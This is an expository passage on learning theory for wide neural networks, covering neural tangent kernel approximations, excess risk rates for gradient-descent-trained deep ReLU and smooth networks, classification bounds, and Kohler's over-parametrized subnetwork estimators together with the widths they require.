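The proofs for least squares, kernels and logistic regression rely on a convex training loss, which a network with hidden layers does not have. If the network is very wide, however, gradient descent can fit the data by changing each weight only slightly. The predictions are nearly linear in the weights over such small changes, so the training loss is nearly convex along gradient descent's path. The network then makes almost the same predictions as gradient descent with a particular kernel, and the guarantees for kernel regression also apply to it.

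### Why small changes are enough

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons,

$$f_W(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\max(0,\,w_r\cdot x),$$

with inputs of length 1. The output weights $a_r$ are random signs that stay fixed, and the inner weight vectors $w_r$ start as standard Gaussian vectors. About half the neurons are active at a given input $x$, meaning that $w_r\cdot x$ is positive.

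Moving each active neuron's weight vector by $2/\sqrt m$ in the direction $a_rx$ raises the prediction at $x$ by 1, because each of the $m/2$ active neurons adds $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt m}=\frac2m$ to the output. With a million neurons, each of these vectors moves by only 0.002. The combined length of all the changes is $\sqrt2$ at any width.

The prediction fails to be linear in the weights only where a neuron switches between active and inactive. A neuron can switch at an input only if $w_r\cdot x$ started within 0.002 of zero, so fewer than one neuron in a thousand does. For all the others, the output changes exactly in proportion to the change in the weights. The network therefore stays close to its linearisation at the start,

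$$f^{\text{lin}}_W(x)=f_{W(0)}(x)+\nabla f_{W(0)}(x)\cdot(W-W(0)).$$

### The neural tangent kernel

The linearisation is a linear model whose features are the entries of the gradient $\nabla f_{W(0)}(x)$. Gradient descent on it is kernel gradient descent with the kernel

$$K^m(x,x')=\nabla f_{W(0)}(x)\cdot\nabla f_{W(0)}(x').$$

For the network above, this is $x\cdot x'$ times the fraction of neurons that are active at both inputs. The fraction depends on the random start, but as the width grows it converges to a fixed number, and the kernel converges to

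$$K(x,x')=x\cdot x'\;\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $x'$. The kernel equals $\tfrac12$ for identical inputs, $\tfrac16$ for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for perpendicular ones. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced this limit in 2018 and named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Every architecture has its own NTK, and deep networks have one that can be computed layer by layer.

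The limit describes infinitely wide networks, so a guarantee for a finite network has to bound how far its training departs from the limit.

### From a deep ReLU network to its target

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* for regression with a network of $L$ hidden layers, each with $m$ ReLU neurons. Inputs have length 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. Gradient descent trains all the hidden layers from random Gaussian weights, while the output weights stay fixed at ±1. Each neuron in the last hidden layer is paired with another that has the same initial incoming weights and the opposite output weight, so the untrained network predicts 0 for every input.

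Three other predictors link the trained network to the target $f^*$: its linearisation, kernel gradient descent with the finite-width kernel $K^m$, and kernel gradient descent with the NTK. Write $t=\eta T$ for the training time after $T$ steps of size $\eta$. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{L^{14/3}t^{4/3}}{m^{1/3}}}_{\substack{\text{network to}\\ \text{linearisation}}}+\underbrace{\frac{L^{14/3}t^{7/3}}{m^{1/3}}}_{\substack{\text{linearisation to}\\ \text{finite-width kernel}}}+\underbrace{\frac{L\,t^4}{m^{1/3}}}_{\substack{\text{finite-width kernel}\\ \text{to NTK}}}+\underbrace{t^{-2\beta}+\frac{t^\gamma}{n}}_{\substack{\text{NTK to}\\ \text{target}}}.$$

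Here $\beta$ is the smoothness of the target relative to the NTK and $\gamma$ the kernel's capacity, as in kernel regression.

**Network to linearisation.** The linearisation is accurate only near the start, so the proof first shows that the weights stay there. It uses the same inequality for squared distances as the proofs for logistic regression, with the starting weights as the comparison point. The starting loss is at most $\tfrac12$ (with half the mean squared error as the loss), so each step adds at most $4\eta$ to the squared distance from the start, and

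$$\|W(k)-W(0)\|^2\le4\eta k.$$

The inequality needs the loss to be nearly convex, which holds only near the starting weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue by induction that if the weights have stayed close so far, the next step keeps them close. At $t=40$, the weights have moved by at most 12.6 in total, however wide the network is.

Ignoring depth, the distance $R$ that the weights have moved limits how many neurons can switch. About $rm$ neurons in a layer start within $r$ of switching. The others switch only if their inputs change by more than $r$, and this can happen to at most about $R^2/r^2$ of them, because the squared changes add up to order $R^2$. The value of $r$ that minimizes the sum of these two counts gives at most about $(Rm)^{2/3}$ switches, which is a fraction of order $m^{-1/3}$ of the layer. This fraction is larger than in the example with one hidden layer because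 the bound also allows for movement concentrated on the neurons that switch most easily.

**Linearisation to finite-width kernel.** The linearised predictor uses the weights that gradient descent on the real network has reached, which differ slightly from those that kernel gradient descent with $K^m$ would have reached. At each step the two updates differ because the network's gradient has changed a little since the start. These differences add up over training, so this error grows faster with $t$ than the error from linearising the network.

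At every pair of inputs, the finite-width kernel and the NTK differ by at most $\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt L\,m^{-1/6}$, plus a smaller term that depends on the input dimension $d$. If kernel gradient descent is run with each kernel, the two sets of predictions at the training inputs drift apart by at most order $\eta\varepsilon$ per step, or $t\varepsilon$ in total. Later steps carry this difference over to the predictions at other inputs, where it can reach order $t^2\varepsilon$. The squared difference in predictions is therefore at most of order $L\,t^4/m^{1/3}$.

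Earlier proofs for networks with one hidden layer showed that $K^m$ has the same capacity as the NTK, using the fact that $K^m$ is an average over independent neurons. This argument fails in a deep network, because the gradient for one neuron depends on the weights in all the other layers. Comparing the two kernel predictors directly avoids the problem but introduces the factor $t^4$.

**NTK to target.** This is the error of kernel gradient descent itself. If $2\beta+\gamma>1$, the familiar stopping time $n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ with a constant step size gives the rate

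$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)},$$

provided the network is wide enough to make the other errors no larger. Up to logarithmic factors, the trained network has the minimax rate for these conditions, including for targets outside the RKHS.

SGD attains the same rate with fewer gradient computations, as it does in kernel regression.

### How wide the network has to be

The width needed is of order

$$m\gtrsim L^{14}\max\Big\{L^8d^3\,n^{7/(2\beta+\gamma)},\;n^{(6\beta+12)/(2\beta+\gamma)}\Big\},$$

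up to logarithms. This is polynomial in the depth, the dimension and the sample size. An earlier analysis of deep ReLU networks by Xu and Zhu needed a width that grew exponentially with depth.

The exponential dependence on depth came from worst-case bounds on how signals grow. One layer can lengthen a vector by some factor $C>1$, so $L$ layers could lengthen it by $C^L$. Random Gaussian layers almost never do this. The ReLU removes about half of the squared length and the scaling of the weights restores it, so the length stays close to 1 from layer to layer, and the small deviations add up instead of multiplying.

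Others had used this fact for classification, but only at the training inputs. Zhou and colleagues need it at every possible input, because excess risk is measured on new inputs. They cover the sphere with a grid fine enough that the fact still holds between grid points, even if each layer expands distances by the worst-case amount. The number of grid points is exponential in $dL$, but a large deviation at any one point is so unlikely that the required width depends on this number only through its logarithm.

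The theorem also does not require the common assumption that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above a positive constant. That assumption fails as the training set grows, because the eigenvalue tends to zero.

The required width is polynomial in $n$ but impractically large. With 10,000 examples, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the factor $n^{7.2}$ alone is about $6\times10^{28}$ neurons per layer. Most of this width comes from requiring $t^4/m^{1/3}$ to be as small as the kernel rate.

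Smooth activations such as the sigmoid need far less width. In a companion paper, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, bound the squared distance between the trained network and kernel gradient descent by

$$\frac{C^L d\,t^4}{m},$$

up to logarithms. Smooth neurons do not switch abruptly, so the error of linearisation depends on the curvature of the network, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. The finite-width kernel also approaches its limit at the rate $m^{-1/2}$ instead of $m^{-1/6}$. In the same example, the factor $n^{2.4}$ in the required width is about $4\times10^9$. But the factor $C^L$ is exponential in depth, and it appears in the bound on the excess risk as well as in the width. With only one hidden layer, the best known width for smooth activations is smaller again. In this example, a result of Mike Nguyen and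 Nicole Mücke requires about $1{,}600\,d^5$ neurons.

These requirements may be much too pessimistic. The companion paper includes an experiment with inputs on a sphere in five dimensions and widths from 64 to 512. Even at these widths, the wider networks followed kernel gradient descent more closely, moved less from their starting weights, and had test errors closer to that of the kernel method.

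### Lipschitz targets and general inputs

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD*, studied networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. They assume nothing about the target except that it is a Lipschitz function of the input. When the labels contain no noise, the proof hardly uses kernels.

It divides the sphere into cells of width $h$. A new input lands in a cell without any training example with probability at most of order $h^{-d}/n$. In every other cell there is a training example nearby, where the trained network nearly matches the target. Because the weights barely move, the network is Lipschitz too, so both functions change by at most order $h$ within the cell. The squared error is therefore of order

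$$h^2+\frac{h^{-d}}{n},$$

and $h=n^{-1/(d+2)}$ gives the rate $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. Training to convergence is safe here, since there is no noise to fit.

With noisy labels the nearby example may be misleading, and training has to stop early. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári then use the stopping time of Yao and colleagues, $n^{1/(2\beta+2)}$, which is never more than $n^{1/3}$ steps. They also have to assume that the target lies in the NTK's RKHS, with $\beta>\tfrac12$. The excess risk is of order

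$$n^{-2/(d+2)}+n^{-(2\beta-1)/(2\beta+2)}.$$

The rate $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ is slow for targets in the RKHS. If the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, the minimax rate for these targets is $n^{-d/(2d-1)}$. With 10,000 examples in ten dimensions and constants set to 1, that is 0.008, compared with 0.22 for $n^{-2/(d+2)}$.

The RKHS assumption becomes stricter as the dimension grows. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári note that the RKHS contains all even functions on the sphere whose first $d/2$ derivatives (rounded up) are bounded. For images with 784 pixels, this condition requires 392 bounded derivatives. A rate close to $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension therefore applies to extremely smooth functions.

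Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, reach the sharper rate with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and noisy labels. The network's excess risk is of order $\varepsilon_n^2$, the error at which bias and variance balance in the kernel stopping rule of Raskutti and colleagues. Earlier optimal results assumed inputs spread evenly over the sphere, but Yang and Li assume only that the inputs are bounded and have a probability density. They recover the rate $n^{-d/(2d-1)}$ as a special case. Requiring a density excludes repeated inputs like those in Kohler and Krzyżak's counterexample.

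### Classification without label noise

Faster rates are possible in classification if the NTK's features separate the two classes with a margin. This means that, in the linearised network, some weight vector of length 1 gives every example a score with the correct sign and size at least $\kappa$. This condition rules out random labels. Ji and Telgarsky earlier proved a risk bound of order $1/(\kappa^2\sqrt n)$ for networks with one hidden layer. With $\kappa=0.1$ and 10,000 examples, that expression equals 1, which is uninformative, while a bound of $1/(\kappa^2n)$ would be 0.01.

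*Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved the faster rate by showing that the weights stay in a small ball and then bounding the Rademacher complexity of the networks inside it, using the fact that few neurons switch. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Lei and colleagues) extended the result to deep networks. Its bound on the generalization gap is roughly the complexity times the square root of the training loss, plus the complexity squared. The complexity is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so once the training loss is close to zero, the squared term dominates and the bound is of order $1/n$.

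Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, reach $1/n$ for smooth deep networks through algorithmic stability instead. They bound the expected generalization gap by

$$\frac{2.2\,\eta\,(G+\frac14)^2}{n}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{k<T}\hat L_n(w_k),$$

where $G$ is the largest gradient of the network's output at the start. An example that the network already classifies confidently has a small loss and a small gradient, so replacing it hardly affects the weights. The sum therefore stays small when training succeeds quickly. The weakness of the bound is $G$, which can grow exponentially with depth. For noisy labels, Taheri and colleagues prove a slower rate of $1/\sqrt n$ towards the best possible loss, after about $\sqrt n$ steps.

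The table omits constants and logarithms, and gives the width for Kuzborskij and Szepesvári at a fixed dimension.

| Result | Network | Assumptions | Width | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, ReLU | deep | regression, $2\beta+\gamma>1$ | $L^{14}\max\{L^8d^3n^{\frac{7}{2\beta+\gamma}},n^{\frac{6\beta+12}{2\beta+\gamma}}\}$ | $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues, smooth | deep | regression, $2\beta+\gamma>1$ | $C^Ld\,n^{\frac{2\beta+4}{2\beta+\gamma}}$ | $C^{L\max(\beta,1)}n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ |
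| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári | one hidden layer, smooth | Lipschitz target, no noise | $n^4$ | $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ |
| Yang and Li | one hidden layer, ReLU | target in the RKHS, noisy labels | large but finite | $\varepsilon_n^2$ |
| Lei and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | classes separated by margin $\kappa$ | $\kappa^{-8}$ | $1/(\kappa^2n)$ |
| Li and colleagues | deep, ReLU | classes separated by margin $\kappa$ | $L^{16}\kappa^{-8}$ | $L^6/(\kappa^2n)$ |
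| Taheri and colleagues | deep, smooth | classes separated by margin $\kappa$ | $\kappa^{-(6L+4)}$ | $e^{O(L)}/(\kappa^2n)$ |

### Classification with any kind of label noise

Ji and colleagues dropped the margin condition. Their theorem covers every distribution with inputs of length at most 1, whatever the true label probabilities. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and gradient descent trains the inner weights on the logistic loss. A factor $\rho$ multiplies the output, and a small $\rho$ shrinks the untrained network's random predictions, which would otherwise interfere with learning probabilities close to one half.

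The theorem compares the trained network with a reference model, an infinitely wide linearised network that does not depend on the training data. The reference model has a weight vector for every possible starting vector of a neuron. Let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be its logistic risk, and let $R\ge4$ bound the length of its weight vectors. After $T=1/(8\varepsilon_{\text{gd}})$ steps, the excess logistic risk is at most

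$$\underbrace{L_{\text{ref}}-L(f^*)+(e^{\tau_0+\tau_1}-1)L_{\text{ref}}}_{\text{reference-model error}}+\underbrace{e^{\tau_1}R^2\varepsilon_{\text{gd}}}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\underbrace{e^{\tau_1}(\rho B+R)\,\tau_n}_{\text{generalization error}}.$$

The reference-model error combines the lowest prediction error such a model can achieve with the error a finite-width network adds in approximating it. The linearisation contributes $\tau_1$, of order $\rho B^{4/3}\sqrt d/m^{1/6}$, where $B$ bounds how far the weights move. Sampling finitely many neurons contributes $\tau_0$, of order $\rho+\sqrt d/m^{1/4}$. The optimisation error falls with more steps. The generalization error contains $\tau_n$, of order $d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$. A reference model with larger weights can predict better, but it raises the optimisation and generalization errors.

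The approximation errors enter as a multiple of $L_{\text{ref}}$ because changing a score by $\tau$ changes the logistic loss by a factor of at most $e^\tau$. When the data are easy and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is small, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ can be of constant size, and a width of about $R^8$ suffices.

Noisy data require more width, and how much more depends on the early-stopping radius. Gradient descent returns the weights with the lowest training loss among those within this radius of the starting weights. A user who knew $R$ for a good reference model could set the radius to $R/\rho$, which limits $B$. An excess risk of order $\varepsilon$ then requires a width of $\varepsilon^{-8}$. If $R$ is unknown, the radius is unlimited, the bound on $B$ grows like $\sqrt T/\rho$, and the required width is $\varepsilon^{-40/3}$.

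For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and all constants set to 1, the network needs $10^8$ neurons if the radius is known and about $2\times10^{13}$ if it is not. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the first width by 256 and the second by about 10,000. Ji and colleagues require about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples in both cases. But when the radius is unknown, $\rho B$ grows like $\sqrt T$, and the generalization error in their bound then requires about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples.

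### Consistency and calibration

For every bounded distribution and every accuracy, there is a reference model with finite weights whose logistic risk is that close to the best possible (after a constant is appended to the inputs). Ji and colleagues use this to prove consistency. Choose any $\xi$ between 0 and 1 and set

$$T=\frac{n^{1-\xi}}8,\qquad m=n^{\frac{40}{3}(1-\xi)},\qquad\rho=m^{-1/8}.$$

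As $n$ grows, the logistic risk converges to its best possible value. The inequalities used for logistic regression then imply that the error rate also converges to its best possible value and that the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones.

The stopping time depends only on the number of examples, so a user can compute it without knowing anything about the distribution. With 10,000 examples and $\xi=\tfrac12$, training stops after about 12 steps and the width is about $5\times10^{26}$. The consistency result gives no convergence rate, because the size of the weights a good reference model needs depends on the unknown probabilities.

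When labels are noisy, the guarantee requires training to stop before a wide network reaches zero training error. The kernel approximation doesn't require stopping that early, because the network can still behave like its linearisation when the training error reaches zero.

Ji and colleagues argue that bounds of this type need not be vacuous. They trained linear predictors on the starting features to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, and stopped when the norm of the weights divided by $\sqrt n$ was about $\tfrac12$, which is below the logistic risk of guessing, 0.69. The test risk was about 0.01 for 1 against 5 and 0.08 for 3 against 5. However, the generalization error in the theorem also contains $d^{3/2}$, which is about 22,000 for images of 784 pixels, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these data.

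### Interpolation in one dimension

The theorem shows that early stopping works, but not that it is necessary. Ji and colleagues give some evidence that it is necessary when there is a single input variable. A local interpolation rule is a classifier that fits every training label and, wherever two neighbouring training points have the same label, predicts that label everywhere between them. They prove that on noisy data, with high probability once $n$ is large enough, every such rule has an excess error rate above a positive constant that depends on the distribution but not on $n$. The proof assumes there is a region where the probability of the label $+1$ varies continuously and stays away from 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1.

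Suppose the label is $+1$ with probability 80% at every input. The best classifier always predicts $+1$ and errs 20% of the time. Two neighbouring training points both have the label $-1$ with probability $0.2^2=4\%$, so about 4% of new inputs fall between two such points. A local interpolation rule predicts $-1$ there and errs 80% of the time, 60 percentage points more than the best classifier. This adds $0.04\times60=2.4$ percentage points to the overall error rate. More data makes the gaps between training points shorter but also more numerous, so the share of inputs that fall between two $-1$ points stays the same.

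Predicting the label of the nearest training point is a local interpolation rule. A majority vote among a number of neighbours that grows like $\ln n$ is consistent, but it is not a local interpolation rule.

Ji and colleagues did not prove that gradient descent on a network produces a local interpolation rule. The argument also depends on the inputs being one-dimensional, so that two neighbouring points enclose everything between them. In many dimensions, a mislabelled point may affect few new inputs, as in benign overfitting.

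### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

Critics of this theory object that networks in this regime learn no features. The architecture and the random starting weights determine the features before training begins, and gradient descent only changes how the network combines them. Because the bounds keep the network's predictions close to those of the kernel method, the network cannot do much better than that method.

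Even depth adds little in Zhou and colleagues' theorems. At the start of training, the gradients for all layers below the last hidden one are zero, because the contributions of twin neurons cancel. The limiting kernel is the same as for a network in which only the last hidden layer is trained and the layers below it stay random.

Guarantees for networks that stay close to their starting weights can require many more training examples. In the XOR problem, the label depends only on whether two of $d$ coordinates have the same sign. Taheri and colleagues report that guarantees for the kernel regime need about $d^2$ examples, whereas networks whose weights move far enough to find the two coordinates need about $d$, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 coordinates, that is roughly a million examples compared with a thousand. The regression rates also do not improve when the target is a composition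 of simple functions, the case where Schmidt-Hieber's minimiser gains most. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári leave such targets to future work.

Running the kernel method directly also gives the guaranteed rate. For 10,000 examples, it needs a matrix of $10^8$ numbers, which fits in a laptop's memory, while the theorem for ReLU networks requires more neurons than any computer could store.

These theorems bound the population risk of a network trained with a specified algorithm, random initialisation, step size and stopping time. Their proofs track the weights through training, so they account for the optimisation error, which Schmidt-Hieber's theorem leaves open. The theoretical stopping time is unknown, but as in kernel regression, a validation set can be used to choose one.

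These proofs show that gradient descent on a non-convex network can have an optimal guarantee. They do not explain why people prefer networks to kernels, since any advantage over the kernel would have to come from the network departing from kernel behaviour, and the proofs keep that departure small. Zhou and colleagues call guarantees for networks with substantial feature learning an important open problem.

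## Deep networks built from many parallel subnetworks

Guarantees for very wide networks compare the trained network with a kernel method, so they measure the target's smoothness relative to that kernel. Michael Kohler, working with Krzyżak, Drews, Braun, Langer, Walk and others, instead fully specifies a network and its training procedure, and bounds the excess risk without a kernel comparison for regression functions that are $p$-smooth in Stone's sense.

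Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, proved the main theorem. It assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region, that large labels are about as rare as under a normal distribution, and that $p\ge\tfrac12$. For every $\varepsilon>0$, the expected excess risk is then at most a constant times

$$n^{-2p/(2p+d)+\varepsilon},$$

which is Stone's minimax rate apart from the $\varepsilon$. Earlier results reached this rate only at $p=\tfrac12$. Kohler and Krzyżak (2022), in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, proved a rate close to $n^{-1/(1+d)}$ for all $p$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1, using a ridge penalty on the output weights. Drews and Kohler removed the penalty in 2023. With a million examples, ten inputs, $p=1$ and all constants set to 1, the older rate is 0.28 and the new one 0.1.

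### The network and its training

The network is a weighted sum of $K$ small deep networks that share no weights:

$$f_w(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}v_j\,g_j(x).$$

Every neuron uses the logistic activation $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The depth and width of the subnetworks $g_j$ depend on $p$ and $d$ but not on $n$. For $p=1$ and ten inputs, each subnetwork has five layers, a width of 288 neurons and about 253,000 weights. Training has three steps, in which $c$ stands for a different constant each time:

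1. Set every output weight $v_j$ to zero. Draw the first-layer weights evenly from $[-A,A]$ with $A=c\,(\log n)\,n^{1/(2p+d)}$, and the other inner weights evenly from $[-c,c]$.
2. Run gradient descent on all the weights, with the mean squared error as the loss and no penalty. The step size is $\eta=c/(nK^3)$ and the number of steps is $T=cK^3/\log n$.
3. Cut off any prediction larger than $c\log n$ in absolute value.

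The total training time $\eta T$ is only of order $1/(n\log n)$, or about $7\times10^{-8}$ for a million examples. This is enough because, as in other very wide networks, many tiny changes to the weights add up to a large change in the prediction.

### Small movements and limited complexity

The first part of the proof shows that the weights hardly move. With such a small step size, each step lowers the training loss by at least its own squared length divided by $2\eta$. The untrained network predicts 0, so the loss starts at the average squared label, which is at most of order $\log n$ with high probability, and it cannot fall below zero. This limits the sum of the squared step lengths, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns that limit into a bound on the distance travelled:

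$$\|w_T-w_0\|\le\sqrt{2\eta T\,\hat L_n(f_{w_0})}.$$

The right side is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so with a million examples and constants set to 1, the weights of all the subnetworks together move a distance of about 0.001.

The inner weights therefore stay within roughly their initial ranges, which limits how sharply the network's output can vary. Its derivatives of order $k$ are at most of order $KA^k$. A function with such derivatives is close to a polynomial on any small enough cube, and the number of cubes needed for accuracy $\delta$ is of order

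$$A^d\Big(\frac K\delta\Big)^{d/k}.$$

This number acts as a count of free parameters. The logistic function has derivatives of every order, so Kohler can choose $k$ large enough to reduce the second factor to $n^{\varepsilon/2}$, provided that $K$ grows no faster than some power of $n$. This leaves about $A^d$, or $n^{d/(2p+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, and dividing by $n$ gives the rate in the theorem. In the example, the network behaves as if it had about 100,000 parameters for its million examples, regardless of how many subnetworks it contains.

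The $\varepsilon$ in the rate comes from this choice of $k$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ in the same example, the argument uses derivatives of order 2.7 billion. The constant in the theorem depends on $k$, and Kohler does not calculate it, so a rate of 0.1 does not guarantee an error near 0.1 at this sample size.

### A good network near the random start

A class of limited complexity is useful only if it contains a good predictor. Kohler constructs one by dividing the input region into about $n^{d/(2p+d)}$ cubes, or roughly three intervals along each of the ten axes in the example. A Taylor polynomial approximates the regression function on each cube, with squared error of order $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$.

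A fixed number of subnetworks reproduces the polynomial for each cube. Steep logistic functions in the first layer switch the polynomial on as the input passes the cube's lower corner. Their slopes have to be of order $n^{1/(2p+d)}$, up to logarithms, which explains the initial range of the first-layer weights. The later layers multiply numbers in pairs, using the identity

$$xy=\tfrac14\big((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big)$$

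and small groups of neurons that approximate the square.

The output weights in this construction are large, whereas training starts them at zero and can move them only a short distance. Kohler solves this by using many copies of each subnetwork. A single subnetwork with output weight 1 has the same effect as 100 copies with output weight 0.01 each, but the squared length of the weight vector falls from 1 to 0.01. With about $n^{3+d/(2p+d)}$ copies, the output weights of the good network are close enough to zero for training to reach them.

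Its inner weights must also be close to the starting weights. For each subnetwork in the construction, the random start must contain one that agrees with it to within about $n^{-4}$ in every inner weight. This happens with high probability if $K$ is large enough. Any subnetwork that the construction does not need keeps an output weight of zero.

### Descent on a sequence of convex losses

It remains to show that gradient descent reaches a training loss about as low as that of the good network, whose weights we call $w^*$. At each step, Kohler replaces the network by its linear Taylor expansion around the current weights. The squared loss of this linear model is convex in the weights, and at the current point it has the same value and gradient as the real loss. A gradient step on the network is therefore also a gradient step on a convex function, although the function changes from step to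 step. The familiar inequality for squared distances then gives

$$\hat L_n(f_{w_T})\le\hat L_n(f_{w^*})+\frac{\|w^*-w_0\|^2}{2\eta T}+\text{an error of order }\frac1n,$$

up to logarithms. The last term covers the errors of the Taylor expansions, which stay small because the weights travel such a short distance. The squared distance from $w_0$ to $w^*$ is at most of order $n^{-1-2p/(2p+d)}$, so the middle term is of the same order as the rate.

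The proof compares the trained network with $w^*$ rather than the ERM. It therefore does not require finding the ERM, which is NP-hard, and it avoids the optimisation error that Schmidt-Hieber's theorem left open.

### The size of the network

Matching hundreds of thousands of random weights to within $n^{-4}$ takes an extraordinary number of attempts. For $p=1$ and ten inputs, the theorem requires $K$ to grow faster than

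$$n^{1{,}344{,}966}.$$

For a million examples, this number has about eight million digits. The requirement is polynomial in $n$, but it exceeds even $e^n$ unless there are more than about 23 million examples. The theorem therefore shows only what is possible in principle.

The result for $p=\tfrac12$ needs far fewer subnetworks. Its inner weights only have to come within $\log n$ of their targets, and $n^{82}$ subnetworks are enough for ten inputs. Most of the increase for smoother functions comes from the precise polynomials they need. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (2026) adds pruning, the removal of parts of a network, to gradient descent.

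### A prescribed number of steps

The number of steps is part of the estimator's definition. The user computes it from $n$ and $K$ before training, so they don't need a validation set to decide when to stop.

Kohler and Krzyżak's 2019 counterexample shows why some restriction of this kind is necessary. In it, the same type of network predicts poorly after training almost to the minimum loss, even though the data satisfy Kohler's assumptions and his estimator therefore predicts well on them. Kohler and Krzyżak attribute the difference to limits on the number of steps, the step size and the initial weights.

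The initial range $A$ balances bias against variance here, as the stopping time does in kernel regression. A larger range allows finer cubes, which reduces the approximation error but raises the parameter count $A^d$. Stopping only has to keep the weights near their initial values, and the exact time matters much less. A newer theorem by Kohler and colleagues obtains the same rate with a total training time of order $1/(\log n)^2$, which for a million examples is about 72,000 times as long as in the earlier theorem if constants are ignored. Because $A$ depends on the unknown smoothness $p$, a user would in principle have to try several ranges and compare the results on held-out data.

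### Dependent examples

That newer theorem, from April 2026, also drops the assumption that the training examples are independent. It allows any $p>0$ and requires exponential β-mixing, which means that the dependence between an example and those at least $s$ places earlier decays at least as fast as $e^{-cs}$. A simple input sequence with this property starts from a standard normal value and then follows

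$$X_{t+1}=\frac{X_t+\xi_{t+1}}{\sqrt2},$$

where the $\xi_t$ are independent standard normal variables. (The theorem itself also needs bounded inputs.)

Examples that lie $(\log n)^2$ places apart are almost independent. The proof replaces them with independent ones, and the probability that this changes anything falls faster than any power of $n$. As a result, the bound on the estimation error contains $n/(\log n)^2$ in place of $n$. The $\varepsilon$ in the exponent absorbs this factor as $n$ grows, but for a million examples $(\log n)^2$ is 191, which leaves the equivalent of about 5,200 independent examples.

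### The remaining gap to exact minimisers

For a target with no structure beyond smoothness, the trained network achieves almost the best possible rate. The gap appears for targets with structure that an ERM can exploit. The table gives the proved rates for a million examples and ten inputs, with $p=1$ where smoothness enters the rate. It leaves out constants, logarithms and $\varepsilon$.

| Target | Trained network | ERM |
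|---|---|---|
| Smooth, no further structure | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of functions of two inputs each | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Inputs on a two-dimensional surface | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Barron-type function | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Composition of functions of two variables | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The sums in the second row are interaction models, in which each term depends on only $d^*$ of the $d$ inputs. Kohler and Krzyżak proved a rate close to $n^{-1/(1+d^*)}$ for them when $p$ is between $\tfrac12$ and 1. The designer builds this structure into the network, rather than leaving it to be learned in training, by including a separate group of subnetworks for every possible set of $d^*$ inputs. This makes 45 groups for pairs of ten inputs and 161,700 for triples of a hundred. The designer must know $d^*$ but not which sets matter. Kohler expects that his theorem extends easily to these models, which would reduce the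 0.01 in the table to 0.001, but he gives no proof.

Kohler and colleagues proved the rate $n^{-2p/(2p+d^*)+\varepsilon}$ for inputs on a $d^*$-dimensional surface. A low-dimensional surface passes through only a small share of the cubes, so the parameter count falls from $A^d$ to about $A^{d^*}$. The network needs no special groups in this case. The user does not have to know where the surface lies, but the initial range still depends on $d^*$.

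The Fourier transform writes a function as a combination of waves, and Andrew Barron's condition requires the sizes of these waves, each multiplied by its frequency, to have a finite total. Barron showed in 1994 that, under this condition, networks fitted by least squares reach a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension $d$, up to logarithmic factors. Braun, Kohler, Langer and Walk proved the same rate for a network with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent, under a related condition. The absence of $d$ from the exponent is partly misleading because, as Kohler notes, the condition essentially requires functions to become smoother as $d$ grows.

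Compositions are the important exception. Suppose the target combines ten inputs through a hierarchy of Lipschitz functions of two variables. The empirical risk minimizer achieves the rate $n^{-1/2}$. The best proved rate for the trained network is $n^{-1/6}$, because the proof uses only the fact that the whole function is Lipschitz. We would need $10^{18}$ examples to bring $n^{-1/6}$ down to 0.001, but only a million to bring $n^{-1/2}$ down that far.

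The present proof breaks down at the complexity bound when each subnetwork has many inputs. An error of $n^{-1/2}$ requires cubes with sides of about $n^{-1/4}$, which in turn require first-layer weights of size $A \approx n^{1/4}$. With ten inputs, $A^d$ is then $n^{2.5}$, far more than the number of examples. In an interaction model, each subnetwork receives only two inputs, so $A^d$ is $n^{1/2}$. ERM theory avoids the problem by bounding complexity by the number of weights in a small network, but this doesn't work for a network with more weights than examples. Kohler lists the extension to compositions as an open problem.

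### Training only the output layer

Kohler remarks that the same rate holds if gradient descent changes only the output weights and leaves the inner weights at their random starting values. The subnetworks are then fixed random features, and training is ordinary least squares on those features. Kohler and colleagues conclude from this line of work that learning the inner weights "is not important" for the estimate.

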